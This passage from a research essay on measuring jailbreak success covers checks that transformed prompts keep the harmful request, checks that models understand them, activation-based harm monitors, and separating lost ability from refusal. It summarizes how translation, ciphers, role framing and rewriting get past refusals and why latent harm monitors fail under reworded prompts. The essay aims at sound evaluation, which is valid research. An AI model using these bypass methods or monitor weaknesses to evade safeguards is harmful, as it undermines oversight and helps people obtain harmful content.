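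These results come from older classifiers and translation systems, and they don't show how often jailbreak prompts change the meaning of the original request. But they are a good reason not to treat an attack's description as evidence that the attack preserves meaning.

A jailbreak researcher could adapt the method with two changes. Raters shouldn't know whether the model complied, because seeing a harmful response could lead them to judge the prompt as more harmful than it is. They should also be asked whether a complete answer to the transformed prompt would supply everything the base request asks for. A transformed prompt that also asks for something extra, such as a story, can pass this test, but a request for general background on the same topic fails.

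Human rating is slow, and laypeople can miss technical changes, such as a different ingredient or software version. A mean rating of 3.28 could come from prompts that all changed slightly or from a mix of intact and badly changed ones, so the share of prompts that no longer make the original request is more informative than the mean.

### Similarity scores and one-word changes

Automated scores are cheaper, and the simplest ones count shared words or characters. Consider an invented base request and two possible rewrites:

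- Base request: "Explain how to forge a doctor's signature."
- Harmless rewrite: "Explain how to verify a doctor's signature."
- Faithful rewrite: "Teach me to fake a physician's autograph."

The harmless rewrite shares six of its seven words with the base request, while the faithful one shares only "to" and "a". A score based on word overlap would therefore keep the harmless one. Whether a request is harmful often depends on a single verb or object, but the score gives that word about as much weight as any other.

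Michel and colleagues compared three standard overlap scores with human ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The score with the highest correlation compared short runs of characters instead of whole words.

Sentence encoders do better with synonyms. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

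$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Texts about the same subject tend to get similar vectors, so a request to forge a signature and a request to verify one may still have similar vectors. Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum cosine similarity to 0.98 before people generally agreed that the edits preserved the meaning. That cut-off was for lightly edited reviews. It would be useless for a short request placed inside a long story, because the extra text lowers the score even if the request is unchanged.

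Entailment models, which estimate whether one statement follows from another, are a better fit in principle. A researcher could rewrite the transformed prompt as a statement about what the user wants and test whether the base request follows from it. For example, "The user wants to verify a signature" doesn't imply that the user wants to forge one. These models make mistakes too, especially on long or indirect texts, so the researcher would need to compare their results with human ratings before relying on them.

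### Asking another model

Two recent jailbreak studies give the comparison to a language model, but they set different standards:

- The judge in *LatentBreak* (2025) fails a prompt that adds a negation, which catches one common kind of one-word reversal. Its instructions also tell it to ignore minor details and to fail a prompt only if the goals or topics are clearly different, so a softened request could easily pass.
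- *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) trained a small classifier on about 7,000 examples. Its labels came from a model that first had to work out what the attack prompt was after and then decide whether this included the original aim. The main nouns and actions had to be there, though synonyms were fine and background details could change.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, include a payload check in their formula for the success rate. In slightly adapted notation, it is

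$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\tau\in T}\; C\big(P_i,\tau(P_i)\big)\cdot H\big(P_i,L(\tau(P_i))\big)$$

$C$ is 1 if the transformed prompt keeps the harmful intent of the base request, and 0 otherwise. $H$ is 1 if the response fulfills that intent, and 0 otherwise. $T$ is the set of transformations the attack can try. Because $C$ and $H$ are multiplied, an attempt counts only if both equal 1.

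Their experiments apply the intent condition to attacks on guardrails, which are separate models that block harmful prompts. The condition is essential there because a guardrail produces no answer to inspect, and letting a harmless prompt through is not an error. For attacks on language models, the experiments rely on a judge that decides whether the response fulfills the original goal.

If the judge were perfect, comparing the response with the base request would be enough to identify real successes, since an answer that delivers what the base request asked for is harmful however the prompt was worded. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) develops this approach by having a model reconstruct the request from the response, and it gives an example of an off-topic answer that an ordinary model judge had scored as a successful jailbreak. But the approach helps little with refusals, which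 contain no answer from which to reconstruct the request, so it can't replace a check on the prompt.

The $\max$ in the formula makes errors in the payload check more serious, because an attack that keeps trying new transformations needs only one to pass. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of the prompts that have lost the request, and the attack generates 20 such prompts for one base request. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge passes at least one is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

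Researchers can measure these errors by mixing in prompts whose status they already know, some intact and some deliberately damaged. Let $s$ be the share of intact prompts that the judge passes, $f$ the share of damaged ones that it passes, and $p$ the share it passes in the study itself. The estimated share of prompts that are really intact is

$$q=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

With made-up values of $s=0.95$, $f=0.50$ and $p=0.86$, the estimate is 0.80. The correction works only if the deliberate damage resembles the damage the transformation does. For example, testing the judge on prompts with whole sentences deleted would overstate its ability to spot a softened verb.

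### Questions with known answers

A judge that sees the base request beside the transformed prompt may read that request into the prompt. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) avoids this with a multiple-choice test. The study embedded harmful requests in longer templates, showed each result to GPT-4o, and asked which of 22 requests it matched best. GPT-4o chose correctly 86.59% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for guessing. The study describes this figure as the mean over 20 templates. It matches 381 correct choices out of 440, so each template was probably tested with each of the 22 requests.

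This is good evidence that the transformed prompts usually kept the original topic, but the test is easier than it looks. The 22 requests represent different categories of harm, so GPT-4o could often have matched a prompt to the right request from the topic alone. For example, if a prompt about forging signatures had turned into a question about the history of forgery, it would still match the forgery request best.

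A multiple-choice check of whether the request has changed would work better if the wrong options were closer to the original request. For a request to forge a signature, a researcher could offer the base request, a request to verify a signature, a question about famous forgers, and "none of these". The wrong answers chosen would then show how the request had changed. The researcher could also ask separately about the action, its target, and whether the prompt asks for instructions or a description. Mathematics questions reworded to sound harmful allow a similar test, because changing the problem often changes its correct answer.

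The results of these tests depend on which model answers them. If that model is more capable than the target, a correct answer shows that the request is still in the prompt, but the target may not be able to find it.

### Checking the attack's code

A researcher who reuses a published attack also has to check that the new code does what the original did. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents turn jailbreak papers into working programs. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, though the rates for individual attacks differed by as much as 20 points.

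Code can produce a similar success rate for the wrong reasons, so Fang and colleagues also compared four of the programs with the original code by hand. They scored each program from 0 to 2 on eight criteria, including its core steps, prompts, search budget and any unsupported additions, and gave the full 2 points when a criterion didn't apply. The totals were 16, 15, 13 and 12 out of 16, and all four passed. The programs lost points for differences such as another default model or backup code that would never run.

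This audit tests whether a copy is faithful to the original attack, but not whether it preserves the base request. If the original attack softens its requests, a perfect copy will soften them too and still score 16 out of 16. Another of their tests has the same limit, because a prompt can have the intended structure and still ask for the wrong thing. In that test, all 50 prompts from one attack had the intended structure.

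For example, Fang and colleagues compared a rewriting attack with a reproduction of it on three base requests. Each version could rewrite a request up to 20 times, stopping at the first success. Both succeeded on the same two requests and failed on the third. One of the two successful requests was for a tutorial on making a weapon. The original program's first rewrite left out the tutorial and asked a general question about how the weapon was made, and this counted as a success. The reproduction failed with two rewrites that mentioned tutorials, then succeeded with a third that didn't.

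The two programs agree closely as a test of the code, but the payload check result is worrying because both stopped at a rewrite that requested less than the base prompt did. An encyclopedia article might answer such a question. Retrying may favor softened requests in general, because a milder request is less likely to be refused, though one case can't establish this. Studies that allow retries should save every rewrite, including the failures, and run the payload check on all of them. If the successful rewrites fail the check more often than the unsuccessful ones, the attack may be succeeding partly because its rewrites request less.

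## Did the model understand the request, and did it see the harm?

A transformed prompt can preserve the base request and still be unreadable to the model that receives it. A comprehension check tests whether that model recovers the request. The check matters most for encodings and translations, which a person with the right program or language can read but the model may not be able to.

Many transformations are also thought to work by hiding the harm, so that the model understands the task but doesn't notice that it should refuse. Testing this requires measuring whether the model recognizes the request as harmful. That measure is the closest thing in jailbreak research to Schachter's anxiety ratings.

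### From repeating a request to acting on it

Suppose a researcher encodes a harmless request for a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler. There are several ways to find out whether a model understands it, from weak to strong:

1. Ask the model to repeat the request in plain words.
2. Ask it to paraphrase the request.
3. Ask it a question about the request, such as who will receive the letter.
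4. Have it write the letter.

A correct repetition shows that the model can turn the code back into text. It does not show that the model understood the text, since a decoding program could do the same without understanding it. The check is also oddly strict, since one wrong letter counts as an error even when the meaning is obvious.

Paraphrasing requires more understanding, because the model has to express the same meaning in other words. But a vague paraphrase can hide a misreading. "The user wants help with a letter" fits the boiler request and thousands of others, so the result depends on how much detail the scorer requires.

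A question can target the action or object that makes a request harmful, with wrong answers close to the right one, as in the multiple-choice payload check. Unlike in that check, the target model has to answer, rather than a more capable one. A correct answer shows that the model identified that detail, but shows little about whether it understood the rest of the request.

Writing the letter is the strongest test, because the model has to treat the text as an instruction and carry it out, as it would in a real jailbreak attempt. But the letter is harmless, so success shows that the model can follow requests in this form, not that it understood a particular harmful request. The harmless task should match the harmful one in encoding, length and kind of output. The researcher should also give the model the harmless task in plain words, since a model that writes bad letters will fail the test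 even if it understood the transformed request.

Researchers have used most of these checks singly. Running all four on the same prompts is a proposal.

A harder comprehension check would be worth running, because a model that passes an easy one may fail it. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), in *All Code, No Thought*, had models reason in 28 ciphers and measured how many mathematics problems they got right. Accuracy could drop sharply even when the models translated the same cipher into English accurately. The strongest models reasoned well in familiar ciphers but struggled with rarer ones. This task was harder than a typical encoded jailbreak, in which the model reads the cipher but can often think and answer in plain language, so encoding a request may impair a model much less. Still, accurate decoding is poor evidence that a model can work with what it has decoded.

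### A translation counted as a jailbreak

The translation result from Nguyen and colleagues, with success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7% under three different judges, mostly reflects whether the models understood the requests. The study sent each of 50 requests to three models in four languages, which gave four responses for each of the 150 request-model pairs.

The refusal-phrase judge counted a combination as a success if at least one of the four responses contained no refusal phrase, and it counted 144 successes. The preference-trained classifier counted 94, and the language model judge counted 4. Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third.

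The researchers' hand review covered only one model, Vicuna, and one response for each of 50 requests. In 31 of the 50 responses, the model merely translated the request into English. A scoring model had picked each response from four available. The preference-trained classifier, which counted 40 of 50 responses as successes, appears to have judged the same set. If it did, it counted at least 21 of the 31 translations as harmful answers, since $31+40-50=21$.

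These responses neither comply with the request nor refuse it. Someone who asks for a defamatory letter and gets their own sentence back in English has received only what they wrote. The model translated the request instead of carrying it out, and a developer might reasonably allow it to translate a harmful sentence. The responses also give no reason to think that Vicuna is safe in Zulu, because they don't show what it would do if it read the sentence as a request.

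Nguyen and colleagues think Vicuna took translation to be the task, which is plausible, since a sentence in a rare language with no other instructions looks like something to translate. But Vicuna may instead have repeated the request in Zulu. The researchers automatically translated every response into English, so the final text would look the same. Reading the untranslated responses would settle which it was. Either way the model misread the task, but only a translation would show that it had understood at least part of the request.

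The figure of 31 in 50 shouldn't be applied to the other two models. It also depends on which responses the scoring model picked, and different picks among the four might have included more or fewer translations.

### Scoring comprehension apart from harm

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), an early study of translation as a jailbreak, had reported this problem three years earlier. It labeled responses "unclear" if they were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Some of these were nonsense or repeated phrases. In others, GPT-4 explained what a virus is when the request was to release one, or took the word "script" in a hacking request to mean a theater play. Sometimes it identified the language and translated the request into English.

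*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) sorts responses into harmful, harmless and unrelated. With translation alone, only the DeepSeek model gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful responses in English. The mix of the three response types varied statistically significantly with language when results were pooled across models, but not within individual models.

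An "unrelated" label is useful, but it comes from the response, and a response can go off topic because the model misread the request or because it was avoiding it. Researchers have to test comprehension directly to tell which happened. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this for models that can fetch web pages, in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. In the main experiment, they gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of a page that would help with it. They recorded whether the model fetched the page and whether the answer it then gave was harmful.

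For the comprehension check, the researchers sent each translated request again in a separate session, without the page or the tool. They told the model to summarize the request in one English sentence and label it harmful or safe, without fulfilling or refusing it. GPT-4o then compared the summary with the original request. The table gives the results for four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and four commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

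| Language | Small open models: goal recovered | Small open models: labeled harmful | Commercial models: goal recovered | Commercial models: labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2% | 67.0% | 99.8% | 90.5% |
| Chinese | 93.6% | 66.3% | 98.9% | 86.0% |
| Hindi | 82.3% | 62.6% | 97.8% | 88.7% |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4% | 49.1% | 91.8% | 83.7% |
| Swahili | 44.0% | 46.3% | 90.8% | 82.6% |
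| Lao | 27.1% | 42.1% | 94.7% | 78.7% |
| Igbo | 10.0% | 33.0% | 73.5% | 75.6% |

The small models could barely read Igbo, so how often they gave harmful answers to requests translated into Igbo would reveal very little about their safety training. The commercial models did much better but still misunderstood about a quarter of the Igbo requests.

Poor comprehension is the main cause of those failures, though some may come from bad translations. Restricting the Igbo requests to those that passed the strictest translation-quality checks raised the small models' score only from 10.0% to 14.2%.

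The check is lenient because GPT-4o had instructions to pass any summary that identified the same goal, target and topic, even if the summary was "softened, made safe, or reworded". This makes sense for testing whether a model can read Lao. But if a model mistakes a harmful request for a milder one and answers the milder one, the result is a false success, and this check may not catch the misreading. The scorer could easily record softened summaries as a separate category.

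### What hidden harm should look like

If a transformation works by hiding harm, the model should be less likely to recognize the harm but should understand the request as well as before. Psychologists call the drop in recognition the convergent part of the check and the unchanged comprehension the discriminant part.

Recognition needs some care to define. As Zhang and colleagues' encoded prompts showed, a model can reject harmful and harmless requests alike, so the share of harmful requests that it flags isn't enough. A better measure is the difference

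$$d_\tau=\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmful},\tau)-\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless},\tau)$$

where both kinds of request have undergone the transformation $\tau$, and "flag" means that the model labels a request as harmful. Let $u_\tau$ be the share of harmful requests whose goal the model recovers. As before, $I$ leaves the request unchanged. The hidden-harm theory then predicts

$$u_\tau\approx u_I \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_\tau<d_I$$

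If $u$ and $d$ both fall, the prompt may simply be hard to read. If neither falls but the model complies more often, the transformation is probably doing something other than hiding the harm.

Nawal and colleagues' results for individual models allow a partial test. They gave the check only harmful requests, so $d$ is unknown, but the share labeled harmful is still informative. For GPT-4.1, translating the requests from English into Chinese had these effects:

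| GPT-4.1 | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the goal (separate session) | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Labeled the request harmful (separate session) | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| Fetched the page | 46.3% | 64.2% |
| Answered harmfully, after fetching | 46.7% | 70.5% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough estimate of how often a request led to both a fetched page and a harmful answer. That estimate rises from about 22% to 45%, even though comprehension and recognition hardly changed. Using Chinese therefore doesn't seem to have concealed the harm from GPT-4.1, at least when the model had just received instructions to look for it.

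The Igbo result is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled 98.6% of the English requests harmful and 67.2% of the Igbo ones. The share of goals it recovered fell by almost the same amount, from 100.0% to 68.3%, so it may have missed the harm only in requests that it couldn't read. The drop in harmful labels may therefore not be the fall in recognition that the theory predicts.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

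The obvious way to measure whether a model recognizes harm is to ask it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked three open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to classify plain English requests. The models were right between 96.5% and 100% of the time on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of ordinary ones.

That is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which small open models labeled only 67.0% of plain English harmful requests as harmful. Both studies drew requests from HarmBench and tested Llama 3.1 8B, but they used different instructions, and 80 of the 296 requests in the later study asked for copyrighted text, which a model might well not consider harmful. If a quarter of the requests can count as harmful or harmless depending on how the question defines harm, the absolute rate isn't very informative. Researchers should keep the question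 the same and compare the answers for the plain and transformed versions.

A model can also label a request correctly after misreading it. GPT-4.1 labeled 92.2% of the Igbo requests harmful but recovered the goal of only 82.4%, so it must have called some requests harmful without knowing what they were for. Perhaps it recognized one alarming word, or assumed that a request sent to a safety classifier was probably harmful. Mixing in harmless Igbo requests would expose such guessing.

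The bigger limitation is that asking a model whether a request is harmful draws its attention to harm. The model may then detect harm that it misses when answering the request. If it labels a transformed request safe even when asked, the disguise has probably worked. But the disguise may still have worked on a request that the model labels harmful, because nothing in the original run prompted it to consider harm.

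### Reading the model's activations

An alternative is to skip the question and look inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest way to look for a concept in them is to take the average activation for a set of harmful prompts, $\mu_H$, and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones, $\mu_N$:

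$$v=\frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_N\rVert},\qquad s(x)=h(x)^\top v$$

Here $v$ is a direction from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones, $h(x)$ is the activation for a new prompt $x$, and the score $s(x)$ measures how far the prompt lies in that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing that direction from the activations led the models to answer harmful requests.

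Researchers often took this direction to measure perceived harm as well. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that perceived harm and refusal are distinct and appear at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. So the activations seemed to reflect harm at the end of the instruction, and the coming refusal or acceptance just before the answer.

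To test whether the harm direction affects the model's judgment, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each prompt. It asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless prompts, the model normally answered "No". Pushing the activations in the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

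The result for the harm direction is good evidence, since a direction that only produced refusals wouldn't make a model say "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence because "No" is itself a refusal-like word. A direction that promotes such words would leave the answer unchanged whether or not it affected the model's judgment. A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online post about the work, asked whether "No" counts as a refusal at all when it answers the question. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly.

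Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. If these readings are right, those jailbreaks do not work by hiding the harm from the model.

*HARC* compared three kinds of successful jailbreak on two open models and found a different pattern for each:

- Role framing lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal.
- Rewriting lowered the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
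- Disguising the request as code lowered both.

The harm signal returned while the models were writing their answers, though it was weaker for code. So a model that fails to register harm in a prompt may still register it in its own response.

These patterns fit the hidden-harm theory for rewriting and contradict it for role framing, but each has other explanations. A rewritten request may get a lower harm score because the rewriting made it less harmful, in which case the lower score is accurate. Only a payload check could rule this out. The returning signal suggests that the answers were harmful, but a milder request can also get a harmful answer. It is also odd that the refusal signal stayed active in prompts that the models answered. For code, harm and refusal scores might also both be low because the model couldn't follow the prompt. Only a comprehension check could distinguish that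 from a successful disguise, though the success of these jailbreaks suggests that the models understood a good deal.

### Do low-resource languages hide harm?

Activation studies disagree about translated prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) concluded that in many languages, models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly at the layer where refusal arises, and that this is a key reason translated jailbreaks work.

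Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) disagree in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of online text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in those with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low. They then used a harm direction from the well-resourced languages to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused.

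However, scores were lower overall in the low-resource languages. Harmful prompts still tended to score above harmless ones, but they less often reached the range where the model refuses. Adding more of the harm direction to the activations restored many of the refusals, and these languages needed a larger amount.

This helps explain why researchers studying similar models can disagree. A fixed cut-off taken from English would count many harmful Yoruba prompts as unrecognized, while ranking Yoruba prompts against each other suggests that the model recognizes most of them. Neither measure is wrong, but they test different things, so a study that uses activations as a manipulation check should report both. I'd hesitate to say that a model "sees" the harm in a Yoruba prompt when the signal is too weak to affect what it does. Aziz and colleagues say only that a complete absence of information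 about harm can't explain many of the failures.

### What the activations may be tracking instead

A score that separates harmful from harmless prompts may measure something other than harm. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on activations and got accuracies above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. On other collections of harmful requests, accuracy fell below 45%, and sometimes to nearly zero.

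To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the grammar, so a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The classifiers still labeled most of these harmless requests malicious, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests to sound less like typical harmful ones, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the classifiers had apparently learned the phrasing of harmful requests.

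Wang and colleagues contrast this with how well the same models classified requests when asked, and conclude that the models understand harm but the classifiers fail to extract that understanding. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the results from asking the models cover only ordinary and openly harmful requests, not the altered ones that the classifiers got wrong. The activation classifiers also did well on ordinary and openly harmful requests when the prompts came from familiar collections.

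A direct reply to Zhao and colleagues came in 2026. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models and began by asking whether the supposed harm signal was really a refusal signal. They looked at prompts on which two models, $A$ and $B$, disagreed about refusing. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that $A$'s signal ranks a prompt that $A$ refused above one that it answered, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for $B$. They calculated

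$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

$\Pi_{AB}$ will be zero if both signals only reflect how harmful the prompts look, because they will then rank the prompts the same way. It will be positive if each signal follows its own model's decisions. The median $\Pi_{AB}$ was 0.04 for the signal at the end of the instruction and 0.23 for the signal just before the answer. For comparison, the probability that a model's first word would begin a refusal scored 0.45. This supports Zhao and colleagues' main claim, since the signal at the end of the instruction has little to do with whether the model will refuse.

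But the signal was weaker when prompts were reworded. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 prompts with misleading wording, including harmful requests surrounded by persuasive arguments and harmless requests that sounded alarming. In the median model, the original method ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, scored 75%. The classifier had far more training examples, but giving the original method the same number raised its score only to 65%.

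The method did especially badly on persuasive framing, which Zhao and colleagues had reported as one of its strengths. In their tests on one model, their classifier caught 75% of persuasion prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. In the later study, Llama Guard 3 did better than their classifier on every model, both on persuasion prompts and overall.

The most relevant test for a jailbreak researcher put the same style of jailbreak wrapping around harmful and harmless requests. The score was the share of harmful prompts the method missed plus the share of harmless ones it flagged, so lower is better and a coin toss would score 1.0. The method scored between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model, which is close to guessing. Llama Guard 3 did better, at 0.50.

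This is a serious problem for using activations as a manipulation check. A lower score could mean that the transformation kept the model from recognizing the harm, or that it made the measurement stop working. The scores in *HARC* are open to both explanations, because the paper used directions learned from ordinary, untransformed requests.

The problem may be fixable. With 2,000 examples of each kind, a better classifier on the same activations ranked the prompts correctly 81% of the time. It also clearly outperformed a similar text-only classifier on persuasive framing. A researcher could improve the check further by testing the instrument on harmful and harmless requests that have both undergone the transformation under study. If the instrument separates them, the model has kept some information about harm, but a failure to separate them is ambiguous.

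For now, asking the model to summarize the request seems the better first check. It needs no access to the model's internals, and the researcher can see from the summary whether the model understood the request. The advantage of activations is that the researcher can record them during the run that produced the answer, without adding to the prompt.

### Checks that change what they measure

Telling the model to decode a request before answering puts the harmful request into the conversation in plain words. That can prompt a refusal, but it can also raise compliance, because the model can now read what it is being asked to do. Either way, the instruction changes the treatment the researcher is studying, a problem psychologists call reactivity.

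Nawal and colleagues' study shows how large the effect of a decoding step can be. They translated the requests back into English before the four commercial models decided whether to fetch the page. The share of harmful requests for which the models fetched it fell from 73.3% to 50.0% in Igbo and from about 55% to 42.7% in Swahili, but hardly changed in Chinese and Hindi. The experiment had another purpose, and it differs slightly from making a model decode for itself, because the researchers did the translating and the English replaced the original text. But a check that removed half or more of the difference between Igbo and English would make the effect of translating requests into Igbo look much smaller than it is.

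The rate in English was 39.1%, so translating the Igbo requests back didn't remove the whole difference. Two rounds of translation may have changed the wording in ways that made refusal less likely.

A researcher who wants to run the check in the same session can measure how much it changes the model's behavior with the four-group design from psychology, sending plain and encoded requests with and without the instruction to decode. Suppose that without the instruction, the model complies with 10% of plain requests and 40% of encoded ones, and that adding the instruction lowers the second figure to 15% and leaves the first unchanged. Encoding then raises compliance by 30 percentage points without the instruction but only 5 with it, so the check has removed most of the effect. This design is easier to run on language models than on people, because the researcher doesn't have to recruit anyone.

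As with human participants, asking the check question after the answer in the same session keeps the question from affecting the answer, but the answer can then affect the check because the model's response is now part of its input. The model may label the request harmful based on the harmful instructions it just wrote, or because that label is consistent with its refusal.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can serve as a check without extra instructions. A model that correctly restates an encoded request in its reasoning has understood it in the same run that tests the jailbreak. If it then discusses whether it should help, it has also noticed the harm. When a model decodes the request unprompted, the decoding is part of its response to the transformation rather than reactivity to the check.

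A model may understand a translated request without restating it, or recognize harm without mentioning it, so the absence of such a remark from its reasoning doesn't show that the model missed either one. Some developers also show users only a summary of the reasoning. Turning on a reasoning mode just for this check changes the treatment again, since the model may behave differently when it reasons first.

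A separate session avoids reactivity, but it can't show what the model understood in the run that produced the answer. Nawal and colleagues matched each result on the comprehension check with the answer to the same request in the main experiment. For the small open models in the four low-resource languages, excluding copyright, they measured how often the models gave harmful answers after fetching the page. Where the model had recovered the goal, the rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in translation. Where it hadn't, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in translation.

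So translation reduced harmful answers only for requests that the models had failed to understand, as expected if confusion rather than caution caused the reduction. But the models also gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests they had apparently not understood. This is probably because the page they fetched was in English and contained the harmful material, so they could pass it on without knowing what the user had asked. Alternatively, the page may have helped them understand the request during the main run.

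A researcher could test this by pairing the same page with an unrelated request in the same language. If the model still relays the harmful material, it is responding to the page, not the request.

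## How can lost ability be told apart from refusal?

A model may give a vague answer to a harmful request because it is holding back or because it can't do any better. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, met this ambiguity when trying to reproduce an earlier study's 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. That study had printed the first lines of what looked like instructions for a bomb. Souly and colleagues generated three complete answers to the same request, and none contained anything useful about explosives. Together, the answers advised the reader to plan the device, gather materials such as sticks and cables, work somewhere safe and clean, and test the result.

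GPT-4's Gaelic may have been too poor for a detailed answer, or GPT-4 may have understood the request but left out the details. A strict judge fails the answer in both cases. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be safe needs to know the cause, because better Gaelic would remove only the first.

### Holding willingness fixed

A researcher can separate lost ability from refusal by applying the same transformation where the model has no reason to refuse, either to harmful requests sent to a model that doesn't refuse or to harmless questions sent to an ordinary model. If the answers are worse than the answers to the same prompts in plain form, refusal shouldn't be the reason. Adding the usual jailbreak test makes this a crossed design, in which plain and transformed prompts are each tested both where refusal is possible and where it is ruled out.

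The scores in this table are made up, and run from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for full help.

| | Model with safety training | Model that doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04: help available without a jailbreak | 0.80: normal ability |
| Transformed request | 0.30: willingness and ability combined | 0.40: ability left after the transformation |

Let $w$ be the share of requests that a model tries to answer and $a$ the average score of those answers, so the overall score is $w \times a$. For the model that doesn't refuse, $w$ is 1 and the table shows $a$ directly. It falls from 0.80 to 0.40, so the transformation costs half of the model's ability. If the safety-trained model has the same ability, its willingness is

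$$w_I=\frac{0.04}{0.80}=0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_\tau=\frac{0.30}{0.40}=0.75$$

The transformation raised willingness from 5% to 75%, but the score is only 0.30, which doesn't show this increase. A later model that was just as willing but lost no ability would score 0.60.

This calculation assumes that the two models are equally able and that the safety-trained model doesn't mainly answer the easier requests. If the second column uses harmless questions instead, the researcher can test the same model throughout, and the column still shows what share of its ability survives. But because the questions differ, dividing one column by the other makes sense only if the harmless questions are as hard as the harmful ones and the researcher scores both the same way.

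### The first experiments

Souly and colleagues ran both versions with 37 jailbreaks. In the first experiment, they applied each jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B trained to undo its safety training. A language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 questions drawn at random from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o answered them.

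Souly and colleagues compared these results with how often each jailbreak kept three safety-trained models from refusing the harmful requests. The jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals tended to reduce both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's accuracy. They concluded that jailbreaks generally harm a model's capabilities, and that this explains why so many reported successes contain useless answers.

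The two experiments have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that overcoming refusals is linked to losing ability. But both measure willingness by searching for refusal phrases, which counts garbled answers as willing. Garbled answers also score low on ability, so the trend could appear even without a real link.

Souly and colleagues ranked jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo by the same kind of phrase search, and the ranking correlated at −0.39 with one based on human ratings. Their claim that the most successful jailbreaks reduce ability most depends on the phrase search, though their evidence that some jailbreaks reduce ability doesn't.

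The estimates for single jailbreaks are also imprecise. If GPT-4o's true accuracy under some jailbreak were 80%, a test of 171 questions would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to show a pattern across 37 jailbreaks, but a drop of three or four points under any one of them could be chance.

Dolphin's scores may also fall because the transformation softened the request. The crossed design doesn't rule this out, so the study still needs a payload check to confirm that the transformed prompt preserves the original request.

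### When willingness doesn't stay fixed

Souly and colleagues assumed that no jailbreak could affect Dolphin's willingness to answer, because Dolphin had lost its safety training. They assumed the same of GPT-4o because the questions they gave it were harmless. Both assumptions need checking.

Even a model without safety training, such as Dolphin, can sometimes refuse. Souly and colleagues say only that Dolphin "often" gives high-quality harmful answers. Their scoring model can't be used to tell refusal from lost ability, because it is instructed to count an answer with no useful information as a refusal. Someone would have to read a sample of Dolphin's failures to see which were refusals.

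How a researcher removes the refusals matters too. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared models that had lost their refusals in different ways:

- Models trained to comply through reinforcement learning pretended to carry out requests whether or not they could. When asked about things that don't exist, they made up an answer nearly every time.
- Models fine-tuned on example answers also made things up at a high rate, but their responses were often confused and they had lost ability more broadly.
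- Models whose internal refusal signal had been suppressed stayed closer to the original, though the results varied between models.

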